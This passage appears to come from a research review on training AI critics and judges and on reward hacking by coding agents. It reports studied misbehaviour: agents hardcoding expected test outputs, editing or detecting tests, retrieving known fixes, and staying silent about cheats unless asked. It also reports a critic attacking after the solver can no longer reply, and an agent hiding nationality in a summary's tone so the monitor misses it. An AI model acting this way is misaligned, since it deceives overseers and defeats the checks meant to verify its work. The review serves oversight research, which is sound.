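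A concurrent experiment in 2026 trained Qwen3-30B to play solver and critic on the hardest two levels of a school mathematics benchmark. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was the judge. The solver's final accuracy was between that from training with the judge alone and that from training with the answer key, much as in Kenton and colleagues' study. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution. In a version with two critic turns, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

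The training method may explain why accuracy rose anyway. It compares eight attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward. If correct solutions get 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7, a critic that lowers these rewards to 0.3 and 0.1 leaves the difference unchanged, so the solver still learns which is better. The difference disappears only if the critic lowers every reward to about zero. This may have happened when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

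A harsh critic can do less harm to the solver than a gullible judge. But a harsh critic would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the judge's verdicts after training, because the judge would reject good work.

Kenton and colleagues argue that this experiment was too easy. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems, and they think this is why the experimenters weakened it by limiting each message to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to fit solutions into the limit. Kenton and colleagues' own policy had no such limit and started with more to learn.

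The objection is stronger for the half of the experiment in which Qwen was also the judge. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and all the training methods did about equally well. The weaker Llama judge left room for the methods to differ, but those results come from a single random seed. The experimenters describe them as signs of life and make no claim about which method is best.

### Does the critic need training at all?

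The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested this without training any model. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model scored each exchange. The group then imitated training by selecting the highest-scoring solutions and the critiques that lowered scores most.

This approach is called best-of-N. If you draw *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keep the best, the probability of picking the one ranked *k*-th from the bottom is

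(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being picked when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. Raising *n* for the solver or the critic shows what happens when either gets better at winning.

On programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on programming tasks, logic puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

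A follow-up comment under the group's post suggests a reason. Even the "unoptimised" critic's score was an average over many critiques of the same solution, and the averaging had a large effect. Picking the harshest critiques made little difference, except on programming tasks with rebuttals. So the result doesn't show that a single untrained critique is enough.

Winning critiques weren't always correct, either. In one published example, the solver guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The successful critique tried a star with two short arms and said the answer should be 4, where the formula gave 6. The judge then gave the solver a 0% chance of winning, compared with 59% after a weaker critique that found no counterexample. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first end and an average of four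 more to reach the other. The formula was wrong, so the critique counts as a success, but the judge had accepted a false calculation.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. Both findings could be right. Best-of-N selects from what a model already writes about one question, whereas training can teach the solver a trick that works on every question and that a frozen critic can't adapt to. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its solvers were close to the maximum score on some tasks, which left the critic little room to help.

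### Where the answer key still got in

No model in Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs learned from the answer key, but the experimenters could see accuracy throughout. They used it to choose the best checkpoint of each run, then reported accuracy on the same validation problems. This slightly inflates every run's peak accuracy. It may also favour debate over the baseline, because debate runs stay near their peak for longer and so have more checkpoints that could score high by chance.

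The paper says that balancing the game took "some care and iteration" but doesn't say how much the answer key guided it. The word limit probably didn't depend on labels, because a critic that writes ever longer messages and wins almost every debate is obviously a problem, and any of the three limits would have worked. The lower learning rate is harder to assess because Kenton and colleagues chose it for stability, which they could have judged from rewards or from accuracy.

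They also tried and rejected other methods, such as showing the judge two solutions at once or making the solver write in numbered steps. In both cases, measuring accuracy against the answer key helped show that the method was worse than the baseline. Without the key, the numbered steps might have looked like an improvement because they are easier to read.

The Qwen experiment relied more explicitly on labels. Before training, the experimenters adjusted the prompts so that the solver's reward correlated strongly with its accuracy, and they put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Arcadia Alignment used the answer key to choose its main tasks, keeping those that Claude solved in at most 60% of attempts, though it found similar trends on a more random selection.

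Using labels this way is reasonable if the resulting recipe works on tasks without labels. None of these experiments tested that, since all their tasks had definite answers. For less clear-cut tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues did this, and their policy learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

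## What does a critic learn when it is trained on the correct labels?

A critic trained on correct labels learns to give the right verdict, but it doesn't automatically learn to give the right reasons or to convince a judge who lacks the labels. Some studies that report better answers after criticism relied partly on the answer key to get them.

| Experiment | Critic had | Who knew the truth, and when | Use of ground truth |
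|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent attempts | Task, record of the attempt | Test suite, after each attempt | Training signal; yardstick |
| General-purpose judge | Question, two responses | Existing labels, during training | Training signal; yardstick |
| Proofs | Problem, proof | Experts, while scoring proofs and criticisms | Training signal; yardstick |
| Planted bugs | Question, program | Contractors, from the moment they planted the bug | Input for raters; training signal; yardstick |
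| Helpful and sneaky roles | Problem, solution | Answer key, throughout training | Training signal for solver and judge; yardstick |
| Critic trained on an answer key | Problem, solution | Answer key, after each verdict | Training signal for the critic; yardstick |
| Self-correction | Problem, own answer | Answer key, after each answer | Input (when to stop); yardstick |
| Customer-service actions | Conversation so far | Annotating models, while labelling | Input for annotators; training signal; yardstick |
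| Open-ended writing | Request, response | Nobody | None in training; yardstick for research reports |

### When only the verdict counts

The simplest training rule rewards a correct verdict and ignores the explanation. Hu and Chong (2026) used this rule in *SWE-CRITIX* to train a 30-billion-parameter model to review coding agents, models that edit files and run commands to fix software on their own. The trained model reads the record of an attempt, then acts as a critic by explaining what went right or wrong and as a judge by saying whether the attempt solved the task.

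The reviewer first learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.5, which compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and explained about 10,000 of them. It then trained with reinforcement learning on the rest of the data, receiving +1 for a verdict that matched the test results and −1 for anything else. The table shows its performance on 43,445 attempts at new tasks. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from the published counts.

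| | Accuracy | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 36% |
| Accepting everything | 66% | 100% | 100% |

After the imitation stage, the reviewer was no more accurate than a rule that accepts every attempt. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 12 points, but about 95% of that gain came from rejecting fewer good attempts. The false-positive rate hardly changed, and false positives would do the most damage if the reviewer supplied rewards. On the smallest of the three task collections, the final reviewer scored 62%, while accepting everything would have scored 68%.

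The test also stayed close to the training data. One agent model in one software framework produced every attempt. The 51,000 tasks came from only 1,655 projects, so the reviewer had probably seen most of the test projects during training. Hu and Chong leave other agents, and training a policy against the reviewer, to future work.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a label-trained judge on several outside benchmarks in *CompassJudger-2*. They had a larger model write judgments, kept those whose verdict matched the label, and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on them with an extra loss term that favours the correct verdict. The judge's score rose from 69.0% to 73.9% on the RMB benchmark and from 23% to 63% on JudgeBench. The RMB gain is probably the better guide to how far the training transfers, because JudgeBench draws on a set of exam questions closely related to one in the training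 data.

### Rewarding the reasons too

A critic rewarded only for its verdict can earn the reward by correctly rejecting a bad proof while citing a flaw that isn't there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a second model to review the first one's criticisms.

Mathematical experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The judge then learned to read a problem and a proof, list the flaws and predict the score. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its first reward was

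1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The experts also scored some of the judge's criticisms, according to whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The second model learned to predict these ratings, and its rating *m* then became a multiplier:

reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × *m*

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5, and the judge gives it 0.5 because of a flaw that isn't there. The first rule still gives the full reward of 1, while the second rule gives 0 if the second model detects that the flaw isn't real and sets *m* to 0.

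With the new rule, the average quality of the judge's criticisms on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the judge learning what that model rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a model that writes a proof and assesses it. If *s* is the judge's score for the proof and *s′* is the score the writer gives itself, the writer's reward is

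0.76*s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

A writer scores higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and higher still for fixing it. It gets 0 for submitting a worthless proof and calling it perfect, up to 0.24 for honestly describing what is wrong with that proof, and up to 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

In the last two rounds of training, the models also took over the labelling. The judge wrote several criticisms of each proof, and the second model checked each reported flaw several times. If the second model upheld enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof was labelled with the score they gave it. If it upheld no criticisms, the proof was labelled 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

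Repeated readings work for flaws the judge sometimes catches. If the judge catches a flaw in 5% of readings, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the judge never catches a flaw, the proof gets a perfect label, and the next judge learns to label such proofs correct.

The final proofs are the best evidence for the method because experts graded them. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. However, the Putnam problems had been public for some time, and solutions may have been in the model's training data. The proofs that completely solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its work.

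This is an impressive result for a judge that works without reference solutions, but the team built each proof writer from the latest judge, so the two were about equally capable. The experiment shows that labels can produce a critic that keeps up with an equally capable proof writer, which is easier than overseeing a stronger model.

### Planting the errors

An expert's scores are only as good as their ability to find the flaw. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by paying contractors to plant bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. The resulting critic, CriticGPT, is several model generations old, but the design is still useful because whoever plants a bug knows where it is.

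The contractor inserted a subtle bug, described it as they would in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model rated highly. CriticGPT saw only the question and the program.

Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs.

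CriticGPT also did well outside its training data. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues then ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and a persuasive false objection could also lower a rating.

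Training on planted bugs also taught the critic to leave out types of error that were rare among them. Searching for longer critiques made it more thorough again, but longer critiques tended to contain more bugs that the critic had invented.

A more serious problem with the headline results is that raters comparing critiques of planted and natural bugs had a description of the bug, which an ordinary user of the critic wouldn't have. McAleese and colleagues also ran a test without this help, in which people had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs was correct, with a critique of each but no way to run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it got one attempt at each critique, while the solver had needed many attempts to produce a working program. Still, a critique that an informed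 rater recognises as correct may be little help to a judge who has to decide whether to believe it.

### Assigning helpful and sneaky roles

Training with labels can also make the solver's solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) assigned a model one of two roles on grade-school math problems. In both roles, the model had to write a solution that a smaller judge would accept, but the solution had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

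The solver had to earn more for any solution that fitted the role than for any that didn't, and more for the more convincing of two that fitted. For example, the reward could be 1 + *v* for a fitting solution and 0 for any other, where *v* is the judge's confidence in the solution, between 0 and 1. The judge trained on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then the solver trained against the new judge, and the cycle repeated.

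Over the rounds of training, the judge became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions contained subtler mistakes. People checking solutions under time pressure got better at judging the helpful ones and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The training therefore helps a human overseer only if the model is playing the helpful role. Developers can enforce that role on tasks where they have labels, but they would have to hope the model keeps playing it on other tasks.

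The helpful solver wrote clear solutions, but it was less accurate than a solver trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the task between two models. One learns only to solve the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the judge can check. The paper reports stable training with no legibility tax.

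### When the critic knows and the judge doesn't

Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct labels in their main debate runs, but in a side experiment they used them to train the critic. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, under one of two reward schemes. The first rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. The second rewarded it when the frozen judge, after reading the critique, reached the correct verdict.

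The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that the reward curves for these two skills aren't directly comparable. They leave the cause of the slow learning open, but suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. The task was also harder than ordinary debate training, where the critic only attacks, because this critic had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

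A label that reaches the critic can improve the final verdict only through the judge. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time by itself and adopts the critic's verdict in a random 20% of cases. If *c* is the critic's accuracy, then

final accuracy = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2*c*

Training that raises the critic's accuracy from 80% to 95% raises the final accuracy only from 72% to 75%. The reward is also a poor training signal for the critic, because a sound critique gets no reward if the judge ignores it, and a misleading one gets the full reward if the judge works out the truth anyway.

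Developers could skip the judge and use the label-trained critic's verdicts directly, as Hu and Chong in effect do. But in Kenton and colleagues' setup, the critic starts out as the same model as the policy, and the frozen judge serves as an independent check. Without the judge, the overseer depends entirely on what the critic learned from the labelled tasks.

A critic can also catch bugs that a classifier misses, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of what a critic could find. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

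### Letting the key decide when to stop

In self-correction, a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some early successes depended on a hidden use of the answer key. After each answer, the experimenters checked the key and stopped if the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this check, allowing up to two revisions:

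| Model and task | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Like a debate that changes a judge's mind, a revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Stopping at a correct answer rules out the spoiling, so accuracy can only rise, however bad the criticism is. The common-sense questions have five options each. A program that responded to every "wrong" by picking an option it hadn't tried yet would correct half of the mistakes in two attempts. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach

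75.8% + ½ × 24.2% = 87.9%

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so blind guessing could account for nearly all of its improvement. Blind guessing would have raised GPT-4's score from 82% to 91%, but GPT-4 did worse than that, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

These models are old, and training can teach a model to decide when to stop. DeepSeekMath-V2 revises a proof without an answer key until it gives the proof a perfect score or runs out of attempts. Its proofs improved as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts, although their own judge scored the proofs in that test.

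### Critiques that give away the answer

A critic that has seen the reference answer can just repeat it. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and the critic supplies the right answer whenever the model is wrong. If the model copies that answer 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 96%, and the critic looks excellent even though it found no errors in the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues document a milder version, in which feedback improved a model's output by supplying part of the task that the first prompt hadn't made clear. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. The feedback then pointed out the missing words. In their replication, this raised the share of words used from 53% to 61%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model used 82% of the words on its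 first attempt, and the same feedback procedure lowered this to 75%.

One precaution is to show the correct answer to whoever labels the training data, but not to the critic. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that handle customer requests, such as refunds, over many steps. A group of AI models, which may see the correct sequence of actions, labels each action as valid or not and explains why. The critic learns to reproduce these labels and explanations from the conversation so far, without ever seeing the correct sequence.

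Some hindsight can still get into the labels. Saeidi and colleagues note that the right label is often impossible to determine from the conversation alone, so they show annotators more than the conversation. A critic trained to reproduce such labels without that extra information can only guess, and it might learn to make up confident reasons for its guesses.

All the training data came from retail tasks. The table shows how often agents with 8 billion parameters completed a task in all four of four attempts:

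| Domain | Before training | Trained on successful runs | CAST agent alone | CAST agent with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 5.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 8.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Telecoms | 5.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Telehealth | 20.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

The critic seems to help in two of the three new domains, but the large jump in telecoms amounts to only three of the 18 test tasks. With the 4-billion-parameter models, adding the critic made the agent less reliable in three of the four domains and no better in the fourth. These results are weak evidence that the critic learned something general.

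None of these experiments measures how much of the improvement comes from the critique revealing an answer. A control could give the model the correct answer with no critique. If the model improves as much as it does with the critique, the criticism added nothing. For a critic without access to the answer key, experimenters could delete any final answer it proposes and see how much of the benefit remains.

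### Critics for tasks without a right answer

Creative writing has no correct answer for a critic to reveal, but a revision can still improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter critic without ground truth.

A larger AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, read the request, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It gave a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique had identified a real weakness, whether the writer had followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text had improved. This score was the critic's reward. To compare critiques fairly, Kim and colleagues had the same writer revise the same draft once for each of four critiques, and rewarded the critic for those that scored above the group's average.

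Before training the writer, they varied only the feedback it received. Drafts started at 72.3 on a 100-point writing benchmark.

| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b's critique | +1.49 |
| Trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the final gain would have come from a second attempt with no feedback. The rest depended on the critique matching the text, and a critique written for another text was worse than none. Researchers who train critics on labels could use the same controls, since a rise in accuracy after revision doesn't show that the model used the criticism.

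Rewarding the critic only for better revisions gave a gain of 2.11, and rewarding it only for critiques that looked good gave 1.90. Both rewards have the same weakness as a reward for the verdict alone, because neither measures whether the criticism caused the improvement.

An AI judge supplied all of these rewards, so the critic could have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best critique as that judge for 89.5% of sampled prompts, which shows that the ranking isn't peculiar to one judge. It doesn't rule out errors that both models share, like those that let Liu and colleagues' policy fool both its gold judge and GPT-4.1. Two further results are more reassuring. On 42 of 50 prompts, human readers preferred texts from a writer trained on the critic's revisions to texts from the original writer. In a separate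 test on research reports, the same method raised the share of reference key points covered from 71.9% to 75.2%, and retraining the critic as the writer improved raised it to 76.1%.

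## Who should see the tests and the outcomes of an action?

A coding agent needs feedback to do good work, but it can use the same feedback to pass the tests without solving the problem. Hiding the tests nearly eliminates this cheating but somewhat reduces honest performance. A training method called MONA instead keeps later outcomes out of the reward for each step. The agent then has no incentive to rig its own future rewards, but it can't learn from outcomes that its overseer failed to foresee.

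| Experiment | Policy had | Overseer had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building large programs | Specification, visible tests | Results of the visible tests | Yardstick (hidden tests) |
| Impossible tasks | Specification, usually the tests | Results of tests that contradict the specification | Yardstick (any pass is a cheat) |
| Fixing known bugs | Project, sometimes its history and the internet | Results of hidden tests | Yardstick |
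| Writing tests, then code | Problem, its own tests | Problem, the policy's tests and code | Yardstick |
| Loan decisions | Application, then only its own summary | Summary, correct decision | Training signal; yardstick |
| Blocking a camera | Grid with boxes | Camera, forecast of each move's value | Used to build the forecasts; yardstick |
| Choosing experiments | Task, current solution | Descriptions of the current and proposed solutions | Training signal; yardstick |

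### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a programmer wants a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. With *k* = 3, the range from 10 to 20 contains two such numbers, 12 and 18. An agent that can read the tests sees that these inputs should give 2. An agent that can only run the tests learns whether its program passed, although an error message such as "expected 2, got 5" also reveals the expected answer. The agent learns nothing from hidden tests, because the developers run them only after it has finished.

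An agent that knows the expected answer can write a program that returns 2 for exactly these inputs, without counting anything. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a study in which agents built large programs. One agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

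Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The gap tended to grow with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Adding more demanding visible tests reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database but increased it by 25 points for the compiler.

The name of this measure is misleading, because a program can have a gap due to bugs rather than cheating. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work in combination. Zhao and colleagues agree that this was not deliberate, and deliberate exploits were rare in their data. Because failing hidden tests doesn't prove cheating, *Countdown-Code* (2026) has an AI monitor confirm each suspected cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to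 what an AI judge could already detect in clear cases.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification. In the counting example, the altered test requires 3 instead of 2. In the "one-off" version, one test has a wrong expected value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so any pass shows that it cheated, and its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

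The benchmark has 103 short programming problems and 349 bug fixes in real software projects, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but in only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that registered as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

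These agents could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the bug fixes fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing, but other agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

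Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, since an agent can hardly adapt its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. The near-zero rate is therefore not evidence that the agents became more honest. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected tests. A drawback of hiding the tests is that honest performance also falls, because a test often settles details that the specification leaves open.

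Other changes reduced cheating without hiding anything. These figures are for the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instructions, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Option to stop and call a person, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Same option, bug fixes | o3 | 49% → 12% |
| One submission instead of several, bug fixes | Average of all models | 38% → 33% |

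The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Limiting agents to one submission also lowered their average score on the solvable tasks from 83% to 80%, so feedback on failed attempts helped both honest work and cheating.

### Do newer models still cheat?

Some newer models cheat often, and the rate depends heavily on the setup. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the short problems from *ImpossibleBench*. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) introduced 20 simpler tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification.

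| Model | Ghosh, one-off problems | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |

No Claude model passed a conflicting task in Ghosh's study. Sonnet's rate was 21.7% with those tasks included. Its 0% rate in the other study may be due to easier tasks, where an agent can be sure that the test is wrong. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier bug-fix tasks.

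Unclear instructions may explain some of this behaviour. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification but also said that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When they added that the specification takes priority, none of the seven models they tested cheated in any of the 280 episodes. Confusion doesn't explain everything, though, because the three models that cheated in the main study recognised the conflict in 95% of their reasoning but clearly reported it in only 27% of episodes.

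Agents sometimes cheated after only reading the tests. In 16 of the 55 cheats Ghosh recorded, the agent wrote the special case into its first program, before it had run any test. The number of earlier failed runs also didn't distinguish cheats from honest attempts. Letting agents read tests but not run them would probably leave much of the cheating unprevented.

An overseer could also ask the agent for a report. When Ghosh requested a final report, the agents admitted the special case all 55 times they cheated. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of their 52 cheats.

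### Hidden tests with the answer in reach

Hiding the tests does little good if the agent can find the solution elsewhere. Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix may be online or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the coding-tool company Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the version history and restricted internet access.

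*ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch and told them not to cheat. When the models had internet access, nine AI judges, deciding by majority vote, flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are uncertain.

Agents may also try to find out about the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored.

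Hidden tests can also reject good work. The original grader for SWE-bench Pro couldn't install its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of their supporting files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that this caused 44 failed runs across two models, and that a repaired grader eliminated these failures.

### Rewarding the forecast instead of the outcome

In all of these experiments, someone other than the agent wrote the tests. An agent that helps write the tests can make them easier for its own work to pass. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how to remove the incentive to do this.

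Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those for later actions. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The forecast may cover the distant future, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action. An agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

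In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes the program. An AI judge checks whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes.

Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers. The agent could write tests that use only primes, all of them correct, and then pass them with a program that always answers "yes". With a varied set of tests, its program might pass only 60%. Ignoring the experiment's small penalties, the rewards would be:

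| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to test writing, ordinary training | Credit to test writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Only primes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the useless tests. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them, even though the judge can't see anything wrong with them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method, using the same rewards for each step. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and earned high measured rewards, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards and wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests. The model was already good at programming, so Farquhar and colleagues first told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected its learning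 in subtle ways.

MONA doesn't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. The agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, as agents did in *ImpossibleBench*. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### When the forecast depends on the outcome

A second experiment shows why the forecast has to be independent of the outcome. An agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

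With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the agent performed about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with a simulated outcome. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the result became the summary's reward. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, even though training still ignored the agent's later rewards. A developer who tries to improve the forecasts by checking how things turn out may therefore bring the cheating back.

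This also limits MONA, because an agent can't learn a strategy whose value becomes apparent only afterwards. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a blunder would have given it a low forecast, and under MONA the eventual win couldn't have corrected that forecast. An agent can still outperform its overseer, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the models of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

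*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on a third experiment, in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box. In the data released with the original experiment, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath checked these figures using the released data, without doing a new full-length training run.

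The original forecasts came from a policy already known to behave well, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced them with forecasts from simple classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. The classifiers also had to learn to recognise cheating, and the main attraction of MONA is that the overseer doesn't need to.

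### Paying only for the doubtful experiments

Outcomes are a safer source of reward when the agent can't influence how they are measured, but measuring them can take a lot of computation. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve machine-learning programs, where testing an idea can mean training a whole model. It trained critics on about 26,500 past experiments to predict whether a proposed change would improve a program, make no difference or make it worse. The larger, 35-billion-parameter critic was right 63.3% of the time on other experiments, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

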